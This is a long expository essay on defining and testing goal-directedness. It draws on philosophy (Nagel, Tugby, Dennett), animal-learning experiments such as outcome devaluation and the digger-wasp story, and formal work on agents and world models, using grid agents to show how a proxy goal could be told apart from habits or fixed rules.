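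Richard Braithwaite, in *Scientific Explanation* (1953), defined plasticity by counting circumstances. A system's present state and the conditions around it together determine what happens next. The system's variancy, for a given outcome, is the set of all conditions under which it will reach that outcome. Its behaviour is plastic if the variancy has more than one member. In the grid, with the coin in its usual place, there are 26 other possible starting squares. C reaches the coin from all 26, B from eight and A from six, so even A, the replay, is plastic by this definition. Telling the agents apart therefore depends mostly on the size of the variancy.

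Ernest Nagel gave the most detailed of these accounts. Tugby, in *Teleology*, sets it out roughly as follows:

1. A system S can be in some state G, and its parts have states that affect whether it is.
2. A primary variation is a change in one part that would take S out of G if the other parts stayed as they were.
3. S is directively organised towards G if, whenever a primary variation within a certain range occurs, the other parts change so that S remains in G or heads back towards it.
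4. The states of the parts must be independent, which Nagel called orthogonal. The state of one part at a given time must not fix the state of another at that same time.

Nagel's main example was the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90%. Drinking a lot of water would raise it if nothing else changed, but the kidneys excrete the excess. Nagel accepted that directive organisation comes in degrees, because some systems can compensate for a wider range of primary variations than others.

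Later authors usually reduce all this to two properties, plasticity and persistence. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, describes plasticity as the ability to reach a goal by different pathways and from multiple starting points, and persistence as staying on course despite disturbances by making internal adjustments. Daniel McShea, in *Upper-directed Systems* (2012), uses nearly the same pair. An agent can be plastic without being persistent, like the planner that looks at the grid once and then moves blindly.

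Jonathan Bennett's *Cognitive ethology* instead adapts an account from the philosopher Charles Taylor, in which an animal has the goal G if it reliably does whatever would soon bring G about, as long as it is physically able to. In the grid, three squares are next to the old place, and an agent reaches it by moving right from the square on the left, down from the one above, or up from the one below. C makes the correct move from all three squares, while A and B make it only from the square on the left.

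### Balls, pendulums and wall-followers

A ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a push, and it gets there from any point on the side. After a gust of wind, a pendulum swings in smaller and smaller arcs until it hangs straight again. Both seem to have persistence and plasticity, though few people would say either has a goal.

Nagel's independence requirement is meant to exclude such cases. Near the bottom of the bowl, the force that returns the ball is roughly F = −kx, where x is the ball's displacement and k is a constant, so the displacement determines the force. Nagel contrasts this with the Watt governor, a set of spinning arms that reduces the steam supply when an engine runs too fast. If someone disconnects the governor from the engine, the arms can be in any position at any engine speed.

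However, the result depends on what counts as taking the system apart. Flattening the bowl would also break the link between displacement and force. Nagel could reply that this destroys the system, whereas unhitching the governor leaves both of its parts intact, but then applying the requirement depends on first deciding what the parts are. The requirement is also little help with trained agents. A program could pair any observation with any action, so policy B meets the requirement as easily as C does. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* proposes adding a different requirement, that the parts of the system work together coherently, but this is harder to test.

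Tugby asks why a defender of the theory shouldn't accept that the ball is goal-directed to a low degree, since it returns to the bottom from within the bowl but not from outside it. McShea does accept this. He also locates the direction in a larger structure surrounding the moving thing, such as the slope of the bowl or the chemical gradient that a bacterium follows. This seems better than adding conditions until the ball no longer counts as goal-directed, because an observer who knows the range from which the ball returns can predict what it will do, whatever the behaviour is called.

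A maze-solver that keeps its right hand on the wall is a harder case. If all the walls connect to the outer wall, it reaches the exit from any starting point and walks along each corridor at most twice. It can escape a very large number of different mazes, so its variancy is far larger than the ball's. Yet its rule contains no reference to an exit. If it starts with its hand on a free-standing pillar, it will circle the pillar forever, even with the exit in plain view. Someone who tested it only in mazes with connected walls would have no reason to suspect this.

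Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* may be a natural case of the same thing. They make detours around obstacles to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it, and they seem to survey the ground first. But Okasha cites experiments that found no planning. The spider chooses its direction at each moment by a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of view, which produces an efficient route in its usual surroundings. The spider still reaches its prey from many starting points, so it satisfies the criterion, but this doesn't show whether it represents its prey or plans a route. An experimenter who knew the rule could probably arrange horizontal lines to send it the wrong way.

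### The wasp and the goose

A digger wasp bringing paralysed prey to her burrow typically leaves it at the entrance, goes inside, comes out and drags it in. In a story cognitive scientists have often repeated, an experimenter moves the prey a few inches away while the wasp is inside. She brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. The experimenter repeats this forty times, and she never drags the prey straight in. The story is supposed to show that an apparently purposeful routine is completely mechanical.

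Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the story to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported in 1879 that a wasp repeated the inspection forty times. But Fabre also found another colony of the same species whose wasps took the cricket straight into the burrow, in one case after two or three trials. George and Elizabeth Peckham tested an American wasp on three days, and she never repeated the inspection more than seven times before taking the prey straight in. Later studies found at most twenty repetitions in one other species and three or four in another. In the largest study Keijzer describes, Jane Brockmann tested 31 wasps, moving each one's prey up to 15 times. Twelve repeated the inspection all 15 times, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for the prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons.

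The repetition may also have a use. Walter Teschner observed that some wasps use the visit to turn around inside the burrow, and Brockmann thought it helped prevent prey from getting stuck in the nest. The wasp finds the prey and brings it back each time, so she is persistent in getting it to the entrance, but she is slow to vary the order of the steps. Over longer periods, digger wasps can be much more flexible. Gerard Baerends and his wife changed the contents of nests of a species that feeds several caterpillars to each larva. What a wasp found on her first inspection affected how much food she brought that day and even the next.

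The greylag goose's egg-rolling is more clearly fixed. In 1938, Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen described how a goose that sees an egg outside her nest stretches out her neck, puts her bill behind the egg and rolls it back. If someone takes the egg away once she has started, she keeps drawing her bill towards the nest, but she stops making the small sideways movements that normally keep the egg from slipping away. The pull is therefore a fixed trajectory, while the sideways movements respond to the egg.

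Removing the egg halfway shows that the egg doesn't guide the pull, but some of the goose's behaviour may still be directed at getting eggs into the nest. If she notices that an egg is still outside and starts again, she shows persistence over several minutes that she doesn't show within the few seconds of a single pull.

### Tugby's argument

All these definitions appeal to what a system does in other circumstances. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, asks whether such facts can be what having a goal consists in. His argument goes roughly as follows:

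1. On the theory that Nagel and the others share, a system is goal-directed if and only if its behaviour is plastic and persistent with respect to some outcome.
2. A system can have a goal that it never reaches. A cat may wait at a mousehole from which no mouse ever comes.
3. In such cases the actual behaviour fits many goals. The cat's crouch would suit a bird as well as a mouse.
4. The theory can't settle the matter by appealing to the cat's intentions, because its aim is to explain goals without using any notion of the same kind.
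5. It must therefore appeal to counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened. The cat is after a mouse because, if a mouse had appeared, the cat would have pursued and caught it.
6. The obvious counterfactual definitions either have counterexamples or become circular or trivial when someone repairs them.
7. Philosophers have had the same difficulty in defining dispositions, such as fragility or solubility, by counterfactuals, and decades of repairs have not produced an agreed definition.

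Tugby concludes that a counterfactual definition looks unlikely to succeed, though he doesn't claim to have proved it impossible. He thinks it is worth considering goal-directedness as a property in its own right.

The sixth premise carries most of the weight. It rests on three kinds of counterexample, which philosophers call finks, masks (or antidotes) and mimics.

A fink removes a disposition at the moment of the test. C. B. Martin imagined a live electric wire attached to a device that cuts the power the instant a conductor touches it, so the wire is live until someone tests it, but no current flows when they do. Similarly, the cat's owner might offer it salmon just as a mouse appears. The cat loses interest in the mouse and doesn't catch it, although it had been waiting for one. An agent that continues to learn while researchers test it could have the same problem, if the test changes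 what it pursues.

A mask is something external that prevents a disposition's usual result without removing the disposition. For example, boron rods stop a chain reaction in a pile of uranium without altering the uranium. Tugby imagines a bird of prey that wants to kill but lives where the prey cast disorienting shadows, so it always misses. In the grid, fog over the top row could hide the coin from D without changing D.

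A mimic produces the result expected from a disposition without having that disposition. David Lewis described a foam dish that isn't fragile but makes a noise when struck, which annoys a person nearby so much that he tears the dish apart. A bird that means to kill its prey but consistently only wounds it behaves as if wounding were its goal. Similarly, policy B mimics C as long as every run starts in the middle row and the end wall stays closed.

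These examples stipulate what the goal is and then show that one counterfactual misidentifies it. An experimenter can test more than one. If the bird attacks again after wounding its prey, wounding was probably not its goal, and if it flies off without attacking again, the stipulated goal becomes doubtful. The counterexamples are therefore a much stronger objection to a definition than to a method of investigation, which needs only enough tests to favour one hypothesis over its rivals.

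### Repairs and alternatives

Lewis dealt with finks by requiring that the internal properties responsible for the disposition stay the same until the result has had time to occur. This is hard to ensure in a cat but fairly easy in a neural network, because researchers can freeze its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and restart it from a saved state. Freezing the weights doesn't stop the agent's memory from changing during a run. It also doesn't rule out masks, because they don't change the internal properties.

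Andrew Woodfield considered restricting the counterfactual to cases without obstacles. But a list of all possible obstacles would never end. If "obstacle" means whatever prevents the outcome, the definition becomes "the system would reach the outcome unless something stopped it", which is true of any system and any outcome.

Goal-directedness could also be a real property that explains the counterfactuals. Tugby suggests that it might be a power, meaning a property that is by nature directed at a result, even if that result never occurs. The cat would then pursue a mouse because it has this power, and the pursuit would be a symptom of the goal. This explains how an agent can have a goal it fails to achieve, though Tugby admits that impossible goals may still be a problem. He describes three accounts of this directedness without choosing between them. The view might be the right metaphysics,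 but an experimenter would run the same tests whether they thought C had such a power or merely a large variancy.

Okasha prefers to look inside the system. He argues that many different goals can fit the same behaviour, and that persistence and plasticity don't even fit all purposeful human behaviour, since people often switch goals or give up. If goal-directed systems have anything in common, he thinks the most promising candidate is an inner state that represents the goal and helps produce the behaviour. If they have nothing in common, "goal-directed" may only be a label for things that remind people of their own deliberate actions. Rajcic and Søgaard think looking inside has limits too, because an agent's surroundings may partly define its goal, so that no inner state encodes all of it. For example, Policy C might store only "ninth square, middle row", and what that refers to depends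 on the layout.

### How wide a range, and who chooses it

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman made a proposal about dispositions that transfers easily to experiments. Something has a disposition, on their view, if it would produce the result in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. This tolerates a few finks and masks, and it allows for degrees. But somebody has to decide which cases are relevant. With the coin in its usual place, the policies reach it from the following shares of starting squares:

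| Starting squares tried | A (replay) | B (rightward) | C (old place) and D (coin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third to eighth squares of the middle row (6) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Middle row, apart from the coin's square (8) | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Whole grid, apart from the coin's square (26) | 23% | 31% | 100% |

An experimenter who tried only the first six squares would conclude that all four policies are perfectly plastic. The result also depends on which outcome the experimenter tests for. If the outcome is "reach the right-hand column", A scores 75% and B scores 100% over the 24 squares outside that column.

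An agent might fail a hard test only because it lacks the capability, but excluding tests that seem too hard can bring back the triviality that spoiled Woodfield's proviso. If an experimenter decides that B can't cope with the top and bottom rows and excludes them, B's score rises from 31% to 100%. Bennett's condition about physical competence suggests that it is better to establish separately what the agent can do. B moves up and down when it goes round a block, so it is physically able to reach the old place from the square above. Its failure to do so is fair evidence against its having the goal.

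The wasp story shows how much the choice of test conditions can influence a conclusion. Its popular version relies on one kind of disturbance and on the colonies that fit its lesson. For trained agents, the equivalent of testing several colonies is to train several copies from different random starting points and test them all. Okasha says that ingenious interventions can often make apparently intelligent behaviour look dumb, and he doubts that anyone will find fully explicit behavioural criteria that remove the need for judgement. Experimenters can at least state the outcome they are testing for and the range of changes before they see the results, so that others can object to those choices.

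The range of conditions to test also depends partly on how the answer will be used. Braithwaite thought it reasonable to predict that a system will reach its goal when the conditions it is likely to meet fall within its variancy. For a robot that will always start from the same position on the same factory line, a narrow range may be enough. Testing whether an agent will pursue a proxy goal in unfamiliar places requires layouts that differ from those used in training. The most useful changes make the old movements lead somewhere else while keeping the suspected goal within the agent's reach.

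## Whether behaviour changes when its consequences change

The tests described so far move an agent, its target or the obstacles around it. Psychologists who study animal learning often instead change what an action leads to, or how much the animal wants the result. A rat that presses a lever to get food should press less once it no longer wants the food, whereas a rat whose pressing is an automatic reaction to the lever should keep pressing.

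### Spoiling the reward

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food regardless of whether they pressed. They then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food, and others an aversion to the free food, by making them ill after they ate it. When the rats could press the lever again, but no longer got food for it, those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than those with an aversion to the free food.

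Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation. The lever produces nothing during the test because, if it still delivered pellets, the rat would taste something disgusting after pressing, which would weaken even a mechanical habit. Without pellets, the rat has to combine two things it learned on separate occasions: pressing produces this food, and this food is now unpleasant. Both groups ate the free food as well as the pellets, and both fell ill, so sickness in general can't explain why one group pressed less.

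Some actions continue after their outcomes lose value, and psychologists call these habits. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) discusses a human example from Gillan and colleagues. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder learned to give rewarded responses as well as healthy participants did. When the experimenters announced that some outcomes were now worthless, the patients more often kept responding for them. But the patients also knew less about which outcome each response earned, so their continued responding doesn't show whether they had unusually strong habits or a weak grasp of what each response was for.

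At least in people, the amount of practice is a poor guide to whether an action will persist after its outcome is devalued. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits in healthy people by training them far beyond what the task required, and failed each time.

### Making the action unnecessary

An experimenter can also keep the food just as attractive but deliver it even without the action. This is called contingency degradation, because it weakens the contingency, the extent to which an outcome depends on an action. In *The Effect of Contingency upon the Appetitive Conditioning of Free-Operant Behavior*, Hammond (1980) trained 57 rats to press a lever for water. Water had one probability of arriving for each second with a press and another for each second without one. At first, water depended heavily on pressing for all the rats. Hammond then moved them to weaker, zero or negative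 contingencies, and their pressing declined accordingly.

The zero contingency is the most informative condition. Rats usually stop pressing when presses no longer earn anything, but here a press was as likely to produce water as before. The only change was that water came just as often without a press. A process that simply strengthened whatever movement came before a reward would still have had just as much to strengthen.

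The experiment in *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* gives exact probabilities. The first press in any second had a 1-in-20 chance of producing a pellet. During degradation, a second without a press had the same 1-in-20 chance. The expected number of pellets in a 20-minute session is therefore:

| Seconds in which the rat presses | Only presses earn pellets | Degraded contingency |
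|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 |
| Half | 30 | 60 |
| All | 60 | 60 |

Free food might reduce lever pressing merely by distracting the rat or giving it something better to do. To control for this, one lever delivers grain pellets and the other chocolate pellets, in separate sessions, while the free pellets are always of the same type. Free chocolate should distract a rat about equally from both levers, but it makes only the chocolate lever pointless to press.

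An animal can also keep performing an action competently without registering that the action has become pointless. In *Updating of action–outcome associations*, control rats pressed significantly less in their third session with free food than in their first. Rats with a small area of the brainstem temporarily silenced showed no significant decline. The groups were small, so this result would be weak evidence by itself, but the difference in how the two groups changed over the sessions was statistically significant.

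A simple formula shows how the two procedures are related. Let v be the value of the food to the rat and c the effort of a press. Then

advantage of pressing = [P(food | press) − P(food | no press)] × v − c

With v = 1 and c = 0.01, the calculation for each second is:

| Situation | P(food given press) | P(food given no press) | v | Advantage of pressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.04 |
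| After devaluation | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | −0.01 |
| After degradation | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | −0.01 |

Devaluation changes what the outcome is worth, and degradation changes the link between the action and the outcome. An animal that keeps track of both should stop pressing the lever in either case. A habit is more like a stored value, here 0.04, that stays the same until new experience overwrites it. If pressing took no effort, a rat could continue after degradation without making a mistake, so the test needs an action that takes effort or competes with something better.

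### A turn or a place

Rats that learn a route to food may learn a movement or a destination. In *Place vs. Response Learning*, Goodman (2021) describes how Edward Tolman and his colleagues compared the two in a plus-shaped maze. The rats started sometimes from the north arm and sometimes from the south. In one task the food was always in the same arm, and in the other the rats always reached it by the same turn. A rat that had to turn right, for example, would find food in the west arm when it came from the north and in the east arm when it came from the south. The rats learned the fixed place much faster, and Tolman's group concluded that heading for a place was the simpler disposition. Many later experiments gave different results. Goodman concludes that either kind of learning can dominate, depending on the amount of training, what the rat can see and other details.

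A version of the maze from Blodgett and McCutchan is closer to the training grid described earlier. In training, the rat always starts from the same arm and finds the food in the same arm, so a learned turn and a learned place produce the same run. The experimenter can then test the rat by starting it from the opposite arm. If the rat repeats its turn, it ends up in the wrong arm, and if it makes the opposite turn, it reaches the arm that had the food in training.

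Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine*, used such a test to find out whether practice changes what rats rely on. As *Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain* describes, the rats trained for seven days before their first test. Just before that test, some received lidocaine, an anaesthetic that temporarily silences brain tissue, in either the hippocampus or the caudate nucleus. Most of the untreated rats went to the place, while rats with a silenced hippocampus showed no preference. After another week of training, most untreated rats repeated the turn, but those with a silenced caudate nucleus went to the place. The rats had evidently kept their knowledge of the place after they switched to repeating the turn, which a purely behavioural test would not have shown.

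This shift doesn't always occur. In *Knockdown of zif268 in the Posterior Dorsolateral Striatum*, 12 rats learned a similar maze and took the same kind of test on days 8 and 16. Place and turn were equally common on both days, although eight of the rats switched from one to the other between tests. A single test of one animal may therefore show only what it relied on that day.

### Habits that steer

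An agent can steer towards a place without wanting anything there. Suppose someone starts a new job and, on the first morning, absent-mindedly drives to their old office. They stop at red lights, follow a diversion round roadworks, and would correct course if something pushed the car off its route. The drive passes the tests for feedback, persistence and plasticity, with the old office as the goal, but it is still a habit, because the driver no longer has any reason to be there.

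The boat's steering rule, o = G(r − x), shows how this is possible. The rule contains the boat's position, x, and the position it aims for, r, but nothing about the value of being at r. If the harbour at the end of the line closed, the boat would hold its line as accurately as before unless something chose a new r. Similarly, when a rat presses a lever out of habit, the habit determines whether it presses, but the rat may still use feedback to get its paw onto the lever from wherever it is standing.

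All four policies in the grid fail a devaluation test. If touching the coin now subtracts a point, the replay (A), the rightward rule (B), the policy that heads for the coin's old place (C) and the policy that heads for the coin (D) all behave as before, because none of them has any input for reward. Even D keeps collecting coins. A frozen policy that can't observe what its outcomes are worth is certain to fail this test, so failing doesn't show which of the four policies it is.

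### A causal definition of agents

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) base a definition of agency on the idea behind these experiments. They propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. By contrast, a rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

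Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse can find the cheese by going right without slipping when the cheese is on the right, or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left:

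P(cheese | chooses right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

P(cheese | chooses left) = (1 − p)q + p(1 − q) = 0.225 + 0.075 = 0.30

The mouse should therefore go right. If q falls to 0.1, the two probabilities swap and it should go left. A mouse that always goes right does as well as any other at first. After the change, it finds the cheese on only 30% of runs and never improves, so it isn't an agent in this sense.

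To include devaluation, we can add a value v for the cheese, which is 1 in the original example:

| Change | p | q | v | Expected value of right | Expected value of left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| Cheese usually on the left | 0.75 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Mouse usually slips | 0.25 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Both of these changes | 0.25 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
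| Cheese becomes harmful (devaluation) | 0.75 | 0.9 | −1 | −0.70 | −0.30 | Left |
| Choice has no effect on position (degradation) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither |

In the last row, both choices are equally good and take the same effort, so a mouse that kept going right may still have noticed the change. When both p and q change, the best choice is the same as at the start, so an experimenter who made only that change might wrongly conclude that the mouse could not adapt.

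Kenton and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of intervention. An object-level intervention sets a variable on one occasion, for example by putting the cheese on the left for a single run. If the mouse learns only from earlier runs, it cannot adapt to this change. A mechanism intervention changes the relationship between variables, for example by changing the probability q, and lasts long enough for the mouse to learn about it. Measuring the result also takes many runs, because the experimenter must wait for the mouse's policy to settle. Most of the tests in the grid, such as pushing the agent or moving the coin for one run, are object-level interventions.

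Mechanism interventions can also show whether an agent wants something for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. Suppose the mouse's chance of getting cheese no longer depends on where it ends up. If it wanted to be on the right only because the cheese was there, it will stop adjusting its choices to changes in the ice. If it keeps adjusting them to end up on the right, it seems to value the position itself. The same experiment could distinguish versions of C and D that kept learning. An experimenter would make the coin's arrival independent of the agent's position, then change how the controls work, and see whether the agent relearned how to reach the old place.

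The result still depends on which variables the experimenter includes. Kenton and colleagues point out that when a model leaves out what an agent values, their procedure treats whatever leads directly to it as the thing valued. An experimenter who left out the coin would conclude that the old place was the goal. Their proof that the procedure identifies agents correctly also assumes that agents always respond to a change in the best possible way, but real agents may learn slowly or badly.

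### The problem of frozen policies

Researchers usually stop training a network before they test it, and a network with fixed weights can't learn a new policy. Kenton and colleagues accept that such a policy is generally not an agent by their definition, but that the process that trained it is, because training in a world with different consequences would have produced a different policy.

They treat the thermostat in the same way. If somebody alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. But designers who knew about the alteration would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. This test is stricter than the feedback criterion, which the thermostat passed. Feedback can still work when actions have less effect, as with the boat whose rudder lost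 half its effect, but if the effect reverses, every correction pushes the boat further from its line.

Kenton and colleagues defend this result. They argue that when the aim is to detect goal-directed behaviour, the relevant system often includes the process that created the agent, and they consider it an important insight that simple agents owe much of their goal-directedness to that process. The defence has some force, because a thermostat is designed to turn the heating on when the room is cold, and an explanation of why it does so would have to mention what its designers wanted.

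For an agent with a proxy goal, however, the defence attributes the goal to the wrong thing. If the coin had been somewhere else throughout training, the training process would have produced a policy that went there instead. That process adapts to the reward for touching the coin, which is the intended goal. On this defence, the proxy goal therefore belongs to neither the training process nor C. Including the training process also doesn't help distinguish C from A, since retraining in another layout could just as well replace one replay with another.

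A better reply to the problem is that a frozen policy may still respond to changes it can observe. Its weights fix how it maps observations to actions, but those observations can include information about consequences. A block on the sixth square changes what a move to the right achieves from the fifth, and C takes another route when it sees the block. A network with a memory can do much more. If the mouse is a frozen network that remembers its last hundred runs, then after q falls to 0.1, its memory gradually fills with runs in which the cheese was on the left, and it begins to go left. From the outside, it appears to have learned as a living mouse would, although its weights are unchanged.

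Schulz and Scheuber distinguish between behaviour changes stored in a language model's weights and those that depend on its context, the text it is given. Changes that depend on context disappear when a new conversation begins, while changes in the weights remain. If a model with fixed weights reads that an action is no longer rewarded, it may stop taking that action in the current conversation but take it again in the next.

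Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, whether the mouse with a memory is an agent depends on how the experimenter describes it. It is an agent if the experimenter treats each run as a separate episode and the memory as part of the mouse, because its policy then changes between episodes. It isn't one if the experimenter treats a hundred runs as one long episode and the memory as something the mouse observes, because its policy then stays the same throughout. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their labels for variables depend on the choice of model. This is a serious weakness in a definition that is supposed to settle whether a network is an agent. It matters less to somebody choosing an experiment, who can report what changed, how the system could have detected the change, and whether it adapted.

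An agent can respond to observable changes without taking account of consequences. Suppose a sign in the mouse's cage shows where the cheese usually is, and a simple mouse follows the rule "go the way the sign points". It adapts perfectly when q changes. But if the mouse also starts to slip most of the time, as in the double change in the table, the rule makes it choose left and it finds the cheese on 30% of runs. A mouse that worked out the consequences of each choice would choose right and find it on 70%. Combinations of changes that the agent never met in training are therefore more informative than single changes for which it might have a ready-made response.

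An experimenter could swap the left and right controls of an agent in the grid without retraining it. If C and D are fixed tables that assign a move to every square, both will walk into the left-hand wall and stay there. An agent with a memory might discover the swap during the run and use the new controls to reach its usual destination. If that destination was the coin's old position, the trip would be much stronger evidence of a proxy goal than the same trip with the old controls, because no sequence or table of moves from training could have produced it.

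### What adaptation implies about knowledge

An agent that does well after many different changes must have learned something about how its world works. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves this for tasks in which the agent sees some facts about its environment and makes one decision, and its utility depends on both the decision and the environment. The environment changes through interventions that act on one variable regardless of the others, such as fixing its value or adding a constant, and through random mixtures of these interventions.

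Suppose an agent makes the best possible decision after every change of this kind. For almost all tasks in the class, someone who knows what the agent would do in each case can work out the causal model of everything that affects its utility, including which variables cause which and with what probabilities.

The proof relies on finding the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose that an agent bets on whether it will rain and wins if it is right. An experimenter who doesn't know how often it rains can force a dry day with probability m and otherwise leave the weather alone. The chance of rain is then (1 − m) × P(rain), and the agent should bet on rain as long as this is above one half. If the agent switches its bet when m reaches 0.375, the experimenter can infer from its decisions alone that 0.625 × P(rain) = 0.5, so P(rain) is 0.8.

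Richens and Everitt also prove a version for imperfect agents. If an agent always comes within a small amount δ of the best expected utility, the causal model recovered from its decisions is approximately right, though the model may leave out weak causal links. Its errors grow in proportion to δ. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions after any of these changes.

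The theorems don't apply directly to the mouse or the grid. They exclude tasks in which the agent's decision affects its utility through the environment, as the mouse's choice does by changing its position. They also concern agents that adapt to a very large set of changes, whereas C copes with new starting squares and blocks but not with swapped controls. And they show that an outsider could reconstruct a model from the agent's decisions, not that the agent's network stores one.

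*General Agents Contain World Models*, a 2025 follow-up by Richens, Abel, Bellot and Everitt, considers agents whose actions do change their environment and who can pursue many different goals, each requiring a series of steps. If such an agent succeeds often enough, its choices can be used to estimate how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The estimate improves as the agent becomes more reliable and can handle longer goals. An agent that only looks one step ahead need not have learned these probabilities.

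These results support the inference that an agent that adapts broadly knows its environment, but they don't show what the agent is trying to achieve with that knowledge. In the first paper the utility function is known from the start, and in the second the agent is given its goals, whereas a proxy goal is one that nobody specified. A detailed world model would help an agent pursue the coin's old location as much as it would help it pursue the coin.

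### Devaluation tests for AI agents

In November 2026, Schulz and Scheuber proposed a devaluation experiment for AI agents, though they have not run it. They want to know whether an AI agent could help psychiatrists choose between two theories of compulsive behaviour, one based on weak goal-directed control and the other on excessively strong habits. The design would go as follows:

1. Train an agent to earn rewards by responding to cues. Train one copy briefly and an identical copy for much longer.
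2. Make one outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing it, or by telling the agent.
3. Test the agent without any feedback, so that it learns nothing from the test.
4. Check whether the agent knows which outcome each response earns.
5. If possible, silence the part of the network that links cues directly to responses, and see whether the agent becomes sensitive to devaluation again.

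The theories predict different patterns in an agent that keeps responding:

| | Weak goal-directed control | Excessive habit |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of longer training | Responds after brief and long training alike | Responds only after long training |
| Knowledge of outcomes | Impaired | Intact |
| Silencing the link from cue to response | Sensitivity does not return | Sensitivity returns |

An experimenter can make the outcome worthless by telling the agent that it no longer has value or by changing the reward without saying so, and these methods test different things. Telling the agent can work even with frozen weights, if the agent can use the information. Changing the reward without saying so requires an agent that still learns or remembers, because a frozen policy that never observes its reward cannot detect the change.

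Language models pose a further problem because their training text describes habits. A model might behave as if it had a habit or a goal because that is how its training text would continue. Schulz and Scheuber suggest a control in which an untrained copy is given a description of the training history. If this copy behaves in the same way, the experiment hasn't shown that training produced the pattern. They also note that many different processes can solve a task this simple, so behaviour alone is weak evidence of which one the model uses. They therefore rely most on silencing, which changes the network while the input stays the same. But this works only if researchers can find separate components for habits and goals, and in current networks the two are usually entangled.

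There is some evidence that contingency affects what a language model learns. In an earlier experiment by Schulz, pairs of identical copies of a small model carried out the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards in each pair depended on what it did. That copy later learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs. The experiment didn't test whether the model would give up an action that had become pointless, so it can't replace a degradation test. Other researchers have taught language models contrasting beliefs about what different people want, to see whose wishes the models follow.

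An experimenter looking for a proxy goal would have to devalue more than the intended outcome. Suppose an agent still goes to the ninth square after learning that the coin is worthless. It may be acting out of habit, or it may have wanted to reach the square all along. The experimenter would next make the square itself unattractive, without letting the agent learn this by walking there, and see whether it still sets out. If it stays away, the visits were probably not just a habit. If it goes anyway, the result is harder to interpret, because a penalty devalues the square only for an agent that cares about penalties, whereas illness changed what Adams and Dickinson's rats liked.

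## Whether a goal or a rule predicts the behaviour better

An observer can adjust either a rule or a goal to fit any set of test results, so one way to choose between them is to compare how well each predicts the agent's behaviour. The idea comes from the philosophy of mind, and researchers have turned it into formulas that score each account.

### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, the observer predicts from the thing's material and the laws of physics. In the design stance, the observer assumes that the thing will do what it was designed to do. Most people predict when an alarm clock will ring this way, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but they have to go back to physics if somebody fills the clock with liquid helium. In the intentional stance, the observer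 treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants.

In Dennett's view, anything that this last strategy predicts reliably and in great detail really has beliefs and desires. He calls belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", but says an observer can detect it only by adopting the strategy and confirm it only by seeing how well the strategy works. The strategy could fail, as astrology, another strategy for predicting people, does as far as anyone knows. In a later passage, reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett says that the patterns in human affairs impose themselves by "absorbing physical perturbations", which is close to what other philosophers call persistence.

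Dennett's intentional strategy, which predicts behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals, works to some extent even for a thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it "believes" the room is warm enough. But the rule "heat when the temperature is below the setting" predicts the same behaviour. To apply Dennett's strategy to a trained agent, an observer needs a way to measure how well a goal and a rule each predict what the agent does.

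### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) call a system a device when the observer describes it only by its input-output rule, and an agent when the observer describes it by what it optimises. Any system can be described both ways, so they calculate which kind of description makes the observed behaviour more probable.

They give three informal examples. A falling stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the shape of its path, while Newton's laws predict it. A thermostat is a borderline case, because a rule and a goal describe it about equally simply. The third example is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. This network plays at a high level even without searching through future moves. It is reactive, but describing its rule would mean listing a vast number of apparently arbitrary weights,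 whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot. A reactive mechanism can therefore count as an agent.

For their experiments they moved a triangle around a grid containing four coloured balloons. The device hypothesis is that the triangle reacts only to the kind of square in front of it and to its own last move. With six kinds of square and four moves, that makes 24 contexts. If the triangle has been in a context n times and made the four possible moves n₁, n₂, n₃ and n₄ times, then

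P(moves in this context | device) = 3! × n₁! × n₂! × n₃! × n₄! / (n + 3)!

The probability of the whole path is the product of the probabilities for each context. The formula averages over every possible set of probabilities for the four moves, treating every set as equally likely beforehand.

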